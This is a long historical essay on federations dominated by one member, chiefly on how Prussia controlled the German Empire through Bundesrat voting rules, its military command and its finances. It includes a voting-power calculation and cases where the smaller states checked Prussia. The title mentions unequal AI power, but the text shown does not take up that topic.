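# Federations dominated by one member: Prussia in Imperial Germany, Russia in the Soviet Union, and what they suggest about unequal AI power

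## When does one member dominate a federation, and what do the others lose?

A federation is a state in which member units, called states, provinces, republics or cantons, decide some matters for themselves and a federal centre (the common parliament, executive and courts) decides the rest. Canada, India, Switzerland and the United States are examples. A federation is lopsided when one unit has far more people, wealth or force than any other. The German Empire (1871–1918) was lopsided, since about three in five of its inhabitants lived in the kingdom of Prussia. So was the Soviet Union (1922–1991), where more than half the population in the later decades lived in the Russian republic (RSFSR).

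The smaller members of such a federation usually have written protections against the largest one. These protections may not be effective, and working out how to test them takes some groundwork.

### Federations, alliances and unitary states

Many later scholars use the political scientist William Riker's definition of a federation, which has three parts: two levels of government rule the same land and people, each level is autonomous in at least one area, and there is some guarantee of that autonomy, "even though merely a statement in the constitution". Henry Hale uses it in *Divided We Stand* (2004), a study of why ethnic federations collapse. Because a state can meet the third condition with only a promise, Hale also requires a minimum of democracy, including direct elections in the regions. By that stricter definition, the Soviet Union became a working ethnic federation only with its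 regional elections of 1990.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) gives a stricter definition than Riker's. In a federation, neither the units nor the centre can change the division of powers alone, and both levels act directly on citizens. In a unitary state, the central legislature can take back any powers it has given the provinces. In a confederation, the units may typically leave, and they can veto many decisions. The centre gives orders to the units' governments, not directly to citizens, and often has no revenue of its own. The North American states between 1776 and 1787 fit that description.

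The point about citizens matters because of enforcement. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill called a union of governments "a mere alliance" for this reason. If the American Congress could act only by sending instructions to the government of Virginia, Virginia's own officers would have to carry them out, and they would not enforce any instruction that most Virginians disliked. The other states could then enforce it only by sending an army, and some of them, sympathising with Virginia, might keep their troops at home or send them to fight on Virginia's side.

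A member of a federation gives up some of its means of self-defence, such as its own tariffs or foreign policy, and needs some assurance that the other members won't use these shared powers against it. Formal checks are meant to provide that assurance. They are written rules that let members block, change or escape a decision, for example through a vote, a veto, an appeal to a court or a right to leave. The *Constitution of the German Empire (April 16, 1871)*, as translated in German History in Documents and Images, contained several. Every imperial law needed a majority in the Bundesrat, the council of state governments, and the reserved rights that particular states had kept on joining could change only with the consent of the state concerned.

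A federation in which every member can veto any decision is hard for anyone to dominate, but it may also be unable to act. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, arguing for the new American constitution in the *Federalist Papers*, opposed vetoes for single states because they expected "tedious delays; continual negotiation and intrigue", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them.

### Mill's third condition

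Mill thought a federation was advisable only under three conditions. Its peoples must have enough mutual sympathy to want to fight on the same side. No member should be strong enough to defend itself alone, because it would then come to feel that it had given up more freedom than the union was worth. There should also be no "very marked inequality of strength" among the members, a condition he considered no less important than the other two.

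Mill thought no single state should be able to rival many of the others combined. He took for granted that members would differ in size, as New York did from Rhode Island and Bern from Zug. But if one state is strong enough to rival many others together, "it will insist on being master of the joint deliberations." If two are, the rest cannot resist them when they agree, and every question becomes a contest between them when they disagree.

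Mill's argument about enforcement suggests why the strong state gets its way, though he doesn't spell this out. A common decision binds a member only if the others could, as a last resort, force it to comply. They can't force a member that is as strong as many of them combined, so the union needs that member's agreement for anything important and can manage without any other member's. A century earlier, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's conditions for a European peace league, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, included a similar requirement that the joint forces be stronger than any single state. A lopsided federation can meet that condition on paper but not in practice if most of the joint forces come from the one state they would have to restrain.

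Mill's example was the German Confederation of his day, a loose league of Austria, Prussia and the smaller German states. He believed that the inequality among its members was enough by itself to reduce the league to almost nothing. It had never produced a common customs system or even a common coinage. It gave Austria and Prussia a legal right to march troops into the smaller states to help local rulers keep their subjects obedient. The minor princes could attach themselves to Austria or Prussia, or intrigue with foreign powers against both.

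The German Confederation is a weaker example than Mill suggests. Besides having unequal members, it was a union of governments only, and Mill himself thought no union of that type could ever be effective. He reports that the first American one broke down within a few years, and he doesn't blame inequality for it. So the Confederation had two defects, either of which might have ruined it, and we can't tell from its failure which one did. It also had two dominant members, Austria and Prussia. Mill offered only a hypothetical about a league with one, which was that without Austria it would make all Germany a dependency of Prussia. Ten years later there was a German union without Austria, with twenty-five member states listed in its 1871 constitution.

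Mill looked to the United States for ways to protect the members of a federation. One house of Congress represents people in proportion to population, and the other gives every state the same number of members, so a law needs a majority of citizens and a majority of states. Mill also wanted an independent court to settle disputes between the central government and the member states, because neither side should judge its own case. The German constitution departed from both principles by weighting states' votes in the Bundesrat and making the Bundesrat the judge of most disputes between states.

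Both devices have limits. Mill says that the equal chamber stops large states from imposing laws only "as far as the mode of representation can prevent". Equal votes govern what happens inside the chamber, but not the army, the treasury or the civil service, and Mill never claims that they can rescue a federation that fails his third condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many scholars think courts tend to favour the centre. If the largest member already runs the centre, a court with that tendency would strengthen the member it was supposed to hold back.

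### How unequal is too unequal?

Mill gave no number, but Hale does for federations whose units belong to particular ethnic groups. He says a federation has a core ethnic region when one such unit has a majority of the population, or a share at least 20 percentage points above that of the next largest unit. He admits that the 20-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The German population figures below come from German History in Documents and Images' *Population Redistribution (1871 and 1910)*, with percentages calculated from its totals. The figures for the other three federations are Hale's and cover only population, not votes.

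| Largest unit | Share of population | Next largest unit | Share of formal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, German Empire | 60.1% in 1871, 61.9% in 1910 | Bavaria, 12.0% in 1871 | 17 of 58 in the Bundesrat (29.3%) |
| RSFSR, Soviet Union | More than half | No figure in Hale | No figure in Hale |
| Northern Region, Nigeria (1960–66) | About 55% | No figure in Hale | No figure in Hale |
| Serbia, Yugoslavia | 42% | Croatia, 20% | No figure in Hale |

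Serbia exceeds Hale's threshold by two percentage points, and the other three have outright majorities. These are all shares of population, which is only part of what Mill meant by strength. Money and soldiers also count, and they may not be distributed in the same way.

The German row shows that vote share can be a poor measure of a member's power. Prussia had 17 votes in the Bundesrat, but would have had about 35 if votes had been proportional to population. Schaumburg-Lippe had one vote for its 32,000 inhabitants, while Prussia had one for every 1.45 million or so, about 45 times as many. Anyone who believes in one person, one vote could object to that on behalf of the Prussians. The same objection applies to any weighting that protects small members, and it gets stronger as the members differ more in size. Prussia dominated the Empire even though the other states had 41 votes and could,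 on paper, outvote it, so something other than the number of votes must explain its dominance.

### Four tests of real autonomy

A unit's real autonomy is what it can decide, refuse, pay for or leave in practice, whatever the written rules. Political scientists measure much of it with the Regional Authority Index. For the index, *Regional Authority* divides a region's power into self-rule, which is authority over the people who live there, and shared rule, which is authority over the country as a whole. The first three tests below borrow from that scheme.

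1. **Can the unit run its own affairs?** Among the index's components of self-rule, as 50 Shades of Federalism's *Measuring Federalism and Decentralisation* sets them out, are the range of policies for which a regional government is responsible and whether that government is autonomous at all or merely a local branch of the centre. A ministry of education that only forwards circulars from the capital fails here, however grand its building.
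2. **Can it refuse or alter a common decision?** This is shared rule. It is the hardest of the four to observe, because a veto that nobody ever uses may be working perfectly (the centre drops any proposal that would provoke it) or may be worthless. The informative cases are those in which a smaller unit openly objected and the largest unit cared about the result.
3. **Can it raise its own money and staff its own offices?** The index has separate entries for independent taxation, for borrowing, and for having a legislature and executive of one's own. A unit with wide legal powers, a budget that arrives from the centre each year and officials whom the centre can dismiss will be careful about how it uses those powers.
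4. **Can it leave, or credibly threaten to?** A legal right of exit is typical of confederations, and Montesquieu wanted one in his ideal "confederate republic". But a right to leave is worth only as much as the prospect of surviving outside.

On the fourth test, the same exit clause may give the largest unit in a lopsided federation a serious threat to leave and the smaller ones hardly any. Mill's second condition was that no unit should be strong enough to do without the union, and a unit large enough to violate his third condition will often violate the second too.

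A unit can also do well on one test and badly on another. Bavaria and Württemberg kept their own postal systems and armies inside the German Empire, so they do well on the first and third tests. But a state could keep both and still be unable to stop an imperial law it disliked, so it seems better to report the four answers separately than to add them into a single score.

### Two routes to dominance

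The most direct way for one unit to dominate is for its government to run the federal centre. Mill describes an early version in England and Scotland, which for about a century had one monarch, two parliaments and no federal institutions. The union worked because a nearly absolute crown could shape the foreign policy of both "according to a single will". Imperial Germany did have federal institutions, but the same people led both them and the Prussian government. The king of Prussia was also German Emperor, and with two exceptions the Prussian prime minister was also imperial chancellor, as German History in Documents and Images notes in its account of the Empire's administration. The other states could therefore keep all their votes while the agenda was still set in Berlin.

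On the other route, the largest unit supplies the centre with people and resources but has few institutions of its own. Burma between 1948 and 1962 is a small, clear example. According to Hale, the core of the country, "Burma proper", had no government or legislature of its own. The Union government administered it directly, and only the ethnic minority states had formal autonomy. People in those states could still easily see the union as rule by the Burmese majority. The Soviet Union mainly followed this route, since its party centre ruled Russia along with the other republics. Russians could see themselves as paying for the others. Boris Yeltsin, the first elected leader of the RSFSR, complained that Soviet policy moved Russian wealth to the minority republics, partly through sales of oil and gas far below world prices.

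The clearest way to tell the two routes apart would be to see who won disputes between the largest member and the centre, but such disputes are rare in both. When the same men hold office in both governments, the two seldom clash, and when the largest member has no government of its own, nobody is there to take its side. The evidence therefore has to come from who appointed whom, who paid, and whose interests gave way when money ran short.

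### Two outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that federations tend to drift towards either a unitary state or secession. In a federation dominated by one member, the smaller members risk losing their autonomy, and the union risks breaking up. One can follow the other, as when a central government tightens its control for decades and then fails.

The first outcome can be mistaken for success because the state survives. Hale finds that half of the post-1945 ethnic federations with a core ethnic region collapsed, and counts Indonesia among the survivors because the Indonesian state continued. But Indonesia had scrapped its federal system in 1950, after less than a year. Hale's count is right for studying whether states survive, but Indonesia's smaller units suffered about as complete a loss as they could.

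A federation's break-up may have causes other than its federal design. Many countries become federations because they are already divided and hope that local self-rule will keep them together, so trouble would be common among them under any constitution. A break-up also leaves the smaller units beside the same large neighbour. They gain independence but lose even their weak vote in what it does.

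## How did Prussia control the German Empire with 17 of 58 votes?

After defeating Austria in 1866, Prussia meant to unite the German states north of the river Main under its own leadership, in a North German Confederation. That autumn the Prussian prime minister, Otto von Bismarck, was recovering his health at Putbus, where he dictated comments on draft constitutions his aides had sent him. German History in Documents and Images' *Bismarck’s “Putbus Dictations” on Germany’s Future Constitution (October–November 1866)* contains two of these dictations in translation. They are good evidence of what he wanted, since he was addressing his own staff. They are also relevant to the German Empire, which took over the Confederation's constitution in 1871 with only minor changes.

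### A federal form that the other states would accept

Bismarck compared two designs. In the first, the king of Prussia would be a true head of state with his own role in making laws, and the council of state governments would become an upper house with few or no Prussian members. In the second, the king would be first among equals, and Prussia would vote in the council alongside the other states. Bismarck thought the German governments would accept the second more easily because it followed federal traditions they knew, "even if it secures the same dominant position for Prussia".

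Bismarck had reason to avoid an open monarchy. In *The German Bundesrath* (1891), the American historian James Harvey Robinson blamed the failure of earlier plans to unite Germany, at Frankfurt in 1848–49 and at Erfurt soon afterwards, on their monarchical form, which would have made the other princes subjects of the Prussian king. The king's own reluctance to take the crown also contributed to the failure at Frankfurt. When some members of the North German parliament asked in 1867 for a ministry responsible to them, Bismarck answered that this would require a monarchical constitution, and that few German princes would exchange their places for that of an English peer.

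In the earlier dictation, of 30 October, he had objected that the drafts were too centralised for the southern states ever to join. He wanted a union that looked like a confederation but worked like a federal state, through "elastic terms" that would attract little notice but have far-reaching effects. His clearest example was the war ministry the Confederation would need. The Prussian War Ministry could do the work temporarily until the constitution was ready, and then continue doing it indefinitely.

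Thelen and Karcher (2013), in *Resilience and Change in Federal Institutions*, agree that the federal form made Prussian dominance easier for the other states to accept. The new council resembled the assembly of the old German Confederation, where delegates of independent states had met as equals. Each state's delegation to the council still had its own embassy and diplomatic status. Thelen and Karcher class the Empire as "hegemonic" federalism, in which one state has disproportionate influence over the others, although the states keep considerable powers against the centre.

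Bismarck didn't get everything he proposed in the dictations. He suggested that the 100 highest taxpayers in each district should elect half of the parliament, but the constitution required universal suffrage and direct elections for the whole Reichstag, the elected chamber. He also wanted Prussia's votes in the council to rise to 20 if the southern states joined, but Prussia still had 17 after they joined in 1871.

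### Old votes under a new rule

Bismarck took the distribution of votes from the plenary assembly of the old German Confederation, where Prussia had only four, the same as Bavaria, Saxony, Württemberg and Hanover. Prussia's other 13 votes came from the states it annexed after the war of 1866: Hanover (four votes), Electoral Hesse (three), Holstein (three), Nassau (two) and Frankfurt (one).

Robinson notes that this distribution saved the founders an endless argument, because the German governments had long been used to it. But in the old plenary assembly a single member's opposition could stop a measure, so it made little difference whether a state had one vote or four. Bismarck kept the old numbers but dropped the unanimity requirement, so the vote count now decided whether a measure passed.

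Bismarck had worked out at Putbus how voting would work in the North German Confederation. Prussia would have 17 votes and the other states 26, with 22 needed for a majority. Prussia would win if five of the smaller states voted with it, while its opponents would need 22 of the other 26 votes. He rejected votes in proportion to population because they would leave the other governments "completely silenced". By Robinson's figures, Prussia had some 24 million inhabitants and the other 21 states fewer than 10 million between them. Of those states, only Saxony had more people than Berlin.

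Bismarck also counted on the Reichstag. He thought the Prussian government was unlikely to be in the minority in both assemblies on any major issue, since most of the deputies would come from Prussia. This was the weaker part of his reasoning. The Prussian government could rely on its own votes in the council, but deputies elected in Prussia did not have to support it, and Article 29 of the later constitution freed them from all instructions.

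### The voting rules of 1871

The southern states brought the council, now called the Bundesrat, to 58 votes. Bavaria had six, Saxony and Württemberg four each, Baden and Hesse three each, Mecklenburg-Schwerin and Brunswick two each, and the remaining 17 states one each. Bavaria had gained its two extra votes in the council of the Customs Union, a trade bloc of northern and southern states re-established in 1867 with institutions like the Confederation's. Articles 5 to 8 and 78 of the constitution, as translated in German History in Documents and Images, contain the rules that gave these votes their effect.

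**Bloc voting (Article 6).** A state could send as many delegates as it had votes, but it had to cast all its votes the same way. One Prussian delegate could cast all 17. Officially, delegates voted on behalf of their governments and not by their own judgment. Bismarck said in 1871 that when the Saxon minister von Friesen voted, the Kingdom of Saxony was voting through him. Opponents therefore couldn't split Prussia's votes by winning over some of its delegates.

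Under Article 7, most decisions needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, and Prussia's side won ties. With everyone present, Prussia needed 12 votes from other states to reach 29 and carry a measure. Its opponents needed 30 of the other states' 41 votes. Votes from absent states did not count, so low attendance could help Prussia. If ten of the one-vote states stayed away, Prussia would need only seven votes from the others.

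Under Article 5, Prussia's vote prevailed on bills about military and naval affairs, customs duties and taxes on certain goods whenever it favoured "the maintenance of the existing arrangements". Robinson remarks that German jurists preferred to call this a departure from majority rule, but its effect was a veto. Prussia could preserve an army law or a customs tariff against all 24 other states, but it couldn't use Article 5 to impose a new one, which still needed a majority in both the Bundesrat and the Reichstag.

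Under Article 78, fourteen votes against a constitutional amendment defeated it. Robinson describes the negotiation that produced this number. The North German constitution had required a two-thirds majority, which Prussia could block with its 17 votes out of 43. With 58 votes in total, blocking a two-thirds majority would have taken 20, so the treaty with Baden and Hesse raised the requirement to three-quarters, which 15 votes could block. Bavaria then had the number lowered to 14.

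That last vote changed who held a veto. Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg had exactly 14 votes between them, which was enough to block an amendment under the final rule, whereas they would have needed another ally under the three-quarters rule. Prussia was still the only state that could block an amendment alone, but the smaller kingdoms had gained a strong formal check against it on amendments, because only three governments had to agree.

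Prussia could block constitutional amendments by itself, but this power could only preserve the constitution as it stood in 1871. A state that dominates under the existing rules has less need to amend them than the other states do.

### How much were 17 votes worth?

A state with 29% of the votes can decide the result far more than 29% of the time. The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the result. The calculation below applies it to the vote table in Article 6.

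When all 25 states vote on an ordinary bill, the 24 states other than Prussia can split into yes and no in 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways. The index treats every split as equally likely. For each one, we can check whether Prussia's choice would change the result.

- If the others cast 11 votes or fewer for the bill, it fails whatever Prussia does. With Prussia's support it would still have at most 28.
- If they cast 30 or more, it passes whatever Prussia does.
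- If they cast between 12 and 29, Prussia decides. (At exactly 12, Prussia's support produces a tie of 29 to 29, which Prussia wins.)

Prussia decides the outcome in 15,324,312 of the splits, or 91.3%. The table shows the same calculation for the other states. Its last column rescales the figures to add up to 100% across all 25 states.

| State | Votes | Share of votes | How often its vote decides | Share of total voting power |
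|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 17 | 29.3% | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Bavaria | 6 | 10.3% | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Saxony, Württemberg (each) | 4 | 6.9% | 7.0% | 4.2% |
| Baden, Hesse (each) | 3 | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Mecklenburg-Schwerin, Brunswick (each) | 2 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Each of the other 17 states | 1 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Bavaria had more than a third as many votes as Prussia but less than a tenth of its voting power, because the 41 non-Prussian votes were split among 24 governments. If each of those governments votes by coin toss, their votes largely cancel out. On average they cast 20.5 votes for a bill, and Prussia's 17 votes decide the result unless the others split very unevenly. Prussia's casting vote added little, since Prussia would still have decided the result about 89% of the time if ties had failed.

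Bismarck's refusal to distribute votes by population looks like a good deal for Prussia. A distribution by population would have given Prussia about 35 of the 58 votes, enough to decide every ordinary question alone, and so 100% of the voting power. By accepting roughly half that number of votes, it gave up less than nine percentage points of voting power, and the other governments got a council in which they could, on paper, outvote it.

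The weakness of the index is that it assumes governments vote at random. The small states might have followed Prussia because they feared it or traded with it, which would make 91.3% too low. The figure would be far too high if the other states united against Prussia, since Prussia would never decide anything if all 24 always voted as one bloc of 41. The index gives such a united vote a chance of one in 16.8 million on any particular bill, but a Prussian attack on the rights of the states might well have provoked one. So the 91.3% is best read as a measure of the power the voting rules gave Prussia before anyone knew what the bills would be, and it doesn't measure how often Prussia actually got its way.

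Even a broad opposition would have had trouble reaching 30 votes. The seven other states with more than one vote, from Bavaria down to Brunswick, had 24 between them, so even if they all agreed, they still needed six of the one-vote states. Prussia could win with twelve one-vote states and no larger ally.

Outside the fields covered by Articles 5 and 78, 30 votes could pass an ordinary bill through the council over Prussia's objection. Thelen and Karcher therefore overstate Prussia's formal power when they write that its delegation could block any measure it thought contrary to its interests. Bismarck had allowed for such defeats at Putbus. He wanted any outvoted minority in the council to be able to argue its case publicly before the Reichstag, because Prussia might need to do so one day, and Article 9 gave every delegate that right. Prussia did occasionally lose a vote. Thelen and Karcher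 also report that the larger states usually learned of important bills before their introduction and had a chance to comment. Berlin evidently valued their cooperation, even though Prussia could often have managed without their votes.

### One man in several offices

Prussia had more influence over legislation than its 17 votes alone gave it, because most of the people who prepared, scheduled and spoke for bills worked for its king in some capacity.

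Article 11 gave the presidency of the federation permanently to the king of Prussia, with the title of German Emperor. As emperor, he had little power over legislation. He had no veto, and Robinson explains that he had to publish every law that the Bundesrat and the Reichstag had properly passed. He couldn't propose a bill as emperor either, but the web history *The Bundesrat* points out that he could introduce one through his Prussian delegates. These limits restrained him less than they appear to, because as king he controlled the largest bloc of votes in the Bundesrat.

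The Kaiser had wider powers outside legislation. He represented the Empire abroad, made alliances, and summoned and closed both assemblies. He needed the Bundesrat's consent to declare war unless someone had attacked German territory or the coast. He couldn't keep the Bundesrat from meeting, because Article 14 required him to summon it whenever a third of the votes (20 of 58) demanded it, and the other states could reach 20 without Prussia.

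The emperor also appointed the imperial chancellor, who presided over the Bundesrat under Article 15. The constitution does not expressly require the chancellor to be a Prussian, but Robinson explains why he had to be one. Article 15 allowed "any other member" of the Bundesrat to stand in for the chancellor, so the chancellor himself had to be a member. Members were delegates whom their own governments could recall. If the emperor chose a Bavarian delegate, the king of Bavaria could disqualify him as chancellor by recalling him, even if the emperor wanted to keep him. Only the emperor, as king of Prussia, could recall a Prussian delegate.

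The chancellor was usually also Prussia's prime minister, so he led both the government that decided how to cast Prussia's 17 votes and the delegation that cast them. He also chaired the Bundesrat and set the dates of its sittings. All motions from other states, communications from the Reichstag and petitions went through him, and he could reject petitions that clearly fell outside the council's business. Article 7 required the presidency to put every member's proposal up for debate, so he could not legally withhold another state's bill. But he would see it early, and he knew better than anyone what the Prussian government would accept.

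Bismarck had planned to fill Prussia's places in the council with experts. Since one delegate could cast all 17 votes, the other 16 places were free for generals, senior postal officials, bankers and industrialists, who would do the detailed work on legislation. Together with the other states' delegates, they would face the Reichstag like a bench of ministers. This made a separate federal ministry unnecessary, which Bismarck welcomed because the allied governments might have competed over its appointments.

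By 1888 the Prussian delegation included Prussia's prime minister and its ministers of the interior, war and finance. It is less clear how much imperial legislation the Prussian ministries wrote. Robinson, writing in 1891, says that the chancellor and the senior officials under him drafted bills, and *The Bundesrat* likewise says that imperial ministers originated most of them. So by then Prussian influence on a draft probably came mainly from the chancellor and from the Prussian ministers who examined it in the Bundesrat. Whether imperial or Prussian officials wrote a bill mattered less than it would have if the two governments had had different heads.

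The Bundesrat's committee for foreign affairs was the only one on which Prussia had no seat. It consisted of Bavaria, which held the chair, Saxony, Württemberg and two elected members. Robinson found that the committee had never become important. It did not negotiate or prepare bills, and existed only to receive information about foreign policy. Prussia did not need a seat, because that information came from the emperor, who directed the policy.

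The Bundesrat and the Reichstag also passed many laws that left the details to later ordinances. Robinson, following the jurist Paul Laband, compares writing these ordinances to turning a sketch into a painting. The jurist Albert Haenel counted 35 laws in eleven years that gave the Bundesrat the power to issue them. Other laws gave that power to the emperor, sometimes acting alone. In those cases the emperor, who was also king of Prussia, could fill in the details without a vote from any other state.

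Prussia's power over the Empire lay with its king and his ministers, not with ordinary Prussians. The king and ministers instructed the Prussian delegates, and the Prussian parliament had no say. The parliament was itself far from democratic. Thelen and Karcher note that its three-class voting system guaranteed the dominance of the aristocracy, and they argue that the Bundesrat helped to hold back democracy throughout the Empire. The princes of the smaller states had their own reasons to welcome this, so on some questions they may have voted with Prussia simply because they agreed with it.

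### Soldiers and money

Prussia's military advantage was larger than its voting advantage. Article 60 set the peacetime army at 1% of the population and required each state to supply soldiers in proportion to its inhabitants. Prussia had about 60% of the Empire's people, so it supplied about 60% of the soldiers. Article 63 put the whole army under the emperor's command in war and peace, and Article 64 required all German troops to obey him unconditionally.

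Other articles spread Prussian practice through the army. The other states' uniforms had to follow the colours and cut of the Prussian ones, and the princes could choose only the cockades and other badges. Any order to the Prussian army about administration, supplies or equipment went to the commanders of the other contingents "for observance". Whatever the Prussian War Ministry decided for its own troops therefore became the standard for everyone else's, which kept Bismarck's idea at Putbus almost intact. The orders passed through the Bundesrat's army committee, but the emperor appointed that committee's members, apart from one permanent Bavarian seat and, by separate agreement, seats for Saxony and Württemberg.

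The emperor also appointed the commander of each state's contingent, and its generals needed his approval. Under Article 66, the princes appointed the lower officers unless a military treaty, called a "particular convention", provided otherwise. Saxony and Württemberg used their conventions to secure their committee seats, but the clause also allowed a small state with a few hundred soldiers to sign away the right to appoint its own officers.

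Mill argued that a union can bind a member only if the others can force it to comply. Perhaps 40% of the Empire's soldiers served outside the Prussian contingent, and they too had sworn obedience to the king of Prussia. So although the other states could vote against Prussia, they had no realistic way to enforce a decision it defied. In practice this reinforced Prussia's veto over military law, and it would have given Prussia an effective veto even without Article 5.

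Prussia also had financial influence over the Empire. When customs, consumption taxes and postal income didn't cover the Empire's spending, Article 70 required the states to make up the difference in proportion to their populations, and the chancellor assessed the amounts. Prussia paid about three-fifths of the total. This was a burden, but it also meant that no expensive imperial plan could work without Prussian money.

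### The small states' votes

Prussia could get a majority with twelve one-vote allies, so the independence of the smallest states matters a good deal. Many were in a weak position. Prussian territory completely surrounded twelve of the smaller states, and some were too poor to run a modern administration.

Waldeck is the clearest case. In 1867 its parliament accepted the North German constitution on condition that the principality reach an agreement with Prussia within a year, either to join Prussia or to get other relief from the burdens of membership. A treaty that July handed Waldeck's administration to Prussia. Waldeck kept its prince and its vote in the Bundesrat, but Prussia controlled the vote, according to *The Bundesrat*. That page dates the handover to 1887, while *Waldeck-Pyrmont*, another web history, dates it to 1867, with renewals due every ten years. The surviving record of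 the 1867 treaty supports the earlier date, and 1887 was probably a renewal.

If we count Waldeck's vote as Prussia's, Prussia has 18 votes and needs only 11 more to win. The share of splits in which it decides the outcome then rises from 91.3% to 93.3%, a gain about as large as a one-vote state's entire chance of deciding a vote.

The small states of Thuringia, in central Germany, are harder to judge. Robinson describes a straight-line journey of some 125 miles from Fulda to Altenburg that in 1867 would have crossed 34 borders and the lands of nine monarchs. States this small couldn't easily keep a full-time delegate in Berlin. In 1888 one man was the working representative of Saxe-Weimar, Saxe-Altenburg, Saxe-Coburg-Gotha, both Schwarzburg principalities and the younger line of Reuss. He could cast six votes, as many as Bavaria.

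Sharing a delegate with each other shows that these states were short of staff, but not that they depended on Prussia. The delegate was not a Prussian, and each government could still give him separate instructions. Sharing him might even have made it easier for the Thuringian states to act together, which was their best chance of influencing a council where each of them alone decided the outcome about 2% of the time. Without a record of how the six votes fell when Prussia and the larger states disagreed, we can't count them as Prussian votes the way we can count Waldeck's.

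Prussia gained influence over three more votes in 1911. Alsace-Lorraine, taken from France in 1871, belonged to the Empire as a whole, and until 1911 its commissioners could speak in the Bundesrat but not vote. An amendment then gave it three votes, which it could use only in certain circumstances. *The Bundesrat* attributes control of these votes to Prussia because Prussia appointed the territory's administration.

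## How much autonomy did the other German states still have by 1914?

The southern states agreed to join the union in November 1870, while their troops were fighting beside Prussia's in France. Baden and Hesse signed treaties on the 15th, Bavaria on the 23rd and Württemberg on the 25th, and the treaties took effect on 1 January 1871. According to Robinson, the four states made up more than a fifth of the later Empire. Three of them kept taxes that the northern states had handed over to the union.

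### What the South kept

In *Reichsgründung als Fürstenbund*, a study of the German princes' part in unification, Oliver Haardt (2019) argues that none of the four southern states could realistically have refused to join the Empire. The Customs Union tied their economies to the North, and victory over France had made unification very popular. They could have balanced Prussia only by combining, and their interests were too different for that. Baden had long wanted a German national state, Hesse wanted to reunite with the Hessian lands Prussia had annexed, and Bavaria and Württemberg were old rivals. King Ludwig II of Bavaria told his brother that staying outside was politically impossible because his people and army would resist and the crown would lose its hold on the country.

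Yet the talks nearly broke down several times, and the South won some important privileges. Bismarck had practical reasons to grant them. He had warned in 1866 that too much central power would keep the southern states out, and in 1870 he wanted Ludwig to offer the king of Prussia the imperial crown, which Ludwig did only after long resistance. He also gave up little, because none of the concessions affected Prussia's 17 votes or the emperor's command of every German soldier in wartime.

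| Reserved right | Bavaria | Württemberg | Baden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army in peacetime | Under its own king until mobilisation | Own army corps, on terms set by a military convention | None |
| Post and telegraph | Own service and income | Own service and income | None |
| Railways | Exempt from most imperial railway powers | No general exemption | None |
| Beer and spirits taxes | Own laws and income | Own laws and income | Own laws and income |

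The tax exemptions were financially valuable. Höfer (2017), in *Föderalismus in historisch vergleichender Perspektive*, explains that the exempt states had to compensate the Empire. For beer and spirits, each state paid the common tax's average net yield per head, multiplied by its population. Bavaria taxed beer much more heavily than the North did, so its beer tax brought in several times what it paid the Empire.

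The Empire needed a state's consent to change these rights, but it could offer something in return. In 1887 the three southern states gave up their separate spirits taxes and joined the common one, but they kept their beer taxes.

Windell (1969) notes in *The Bismarckian Empire as a Federal State, 1866–1880* that the Bavarian treaty implied the states could go on exchanging envoys with foreign governments. He cites the constitutional historian Ernst Rudolf Huber, who thought that every German state had this right and that Bavaria had gained no special privilege. The right probably did little for any of them, since the emperor conducted foreign policy.

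Stoltenberg (1955), in *Der deutsche Reichstag 1871–73*, sees a similar exchange behind the North German constitution of 1867, in which Bismarck secured Prussia's supremacy but gave its partners extensive guarantees against arbitrary coercion. Those guarantees best protected what a state already had in 1871. They helped much less in new fields of policy, where the other states had to win votes or persuade Berlin to drop a plan.

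### Three Prussian setbacks

In 1876, Bismarck wanted the Empire to buy Germany's railways, beginning with Prussia's own. The Prussian parliament approved the offer, but Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg opposed the plan. Bismarck expected resistance and never put the plan to a vote in the Bundesrat, so the other states checked him without having to vote it down.

He also had opponents beyond the other states. In December 1877, he wrote that the other states would try to turn a proposed imperial railway law into "a magna charta for particularism", meaning a charter for their separate interests. He expected them to find allies among the big private railway companies and the governments that operated railways. As Windell quotes him, he counted the Prussian government among those governments.

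So the smaller states were only partly responsible for blocking the Empire's railway plans, and doing so did not weaken Prussia. Prussia kept the largest state railway network in Germany and, from 1879, enlarged it by buying private lines in its own territory.

In 1877, Prussia proposed in the Bundesrat that the Empire's new final court of appeal sit in Berlin, but the other states chose Leipzig, in Saxony. If every state voted, they needed at least 30 of the 58 votes. Berlin's supporters then tried to reverse the choice in the Reichstag and lost by 213 votes to 142. The register of the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's printed records, dates the third reading to 24 March and the law to 11 April.

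The Spectator, a British weekly, called this Prussia's first severe defeat in imperial affairs. A week later it attributed the result mainly to a wish for impartial judges. Many deputies distrusted the Berlin courts because of their record in press and political cases. In Prussia, as elsewhere in Germany, judges trained under the government and depended on it for promotion. The respected commercial court of appeal was also already in Leipzig.

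At least 52 of the 213 deputies who voted for Leipzig must have represented Prussian constituencies, because those outside Prussia elected only 161 of the 397 deputies. The Prussian government was therefore in the minority in both chambers, which Bismarck had assumed at Putbus would rarely happen.

It is less clear how much Bismarck minded. Eduard Lasker, a liberal deputy, said in the debate that Prussia had not pursued the matter with any energy and that the chancellor had been completely neutral. The Spectator also thought, in its first report, that Bismarck would not have been greatly displeased if the Reichstag had overturned the choice of Leipzig. The vote shows that the smaller states could win when the subject mattered to them and Prussia's leaders were half-hearted, but not what would have happened if Berlin had fought hard.

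The 1880 vote on stamp duties is a more informative case, because Bismarck cared about the result. In February he proposed imperial stamp duties on securities, cheques, lottery tickets, receipts and several other documents, as part of a tax reform he considered essential. On 3 April the Bundesrat voted to exempt receipts for money paid out on postal orders and for certain other postal payments.

Die Grenzboten's *Politische Briefe*, a series in a magazine sympathetic to Bismarck, reports that Prussia (17 votes), Bavaria (6), Saxony (4) and Waldeck (1) lost by 28 votes to 30. The remaining states had exactly 30 votes between them, so all of them must have voted against Prussia. Because Prussia won ties, it would have won if a single one-vote state had changed sides. Its power to preserve existing taxes did not help, because it was trying to introduce a new one.

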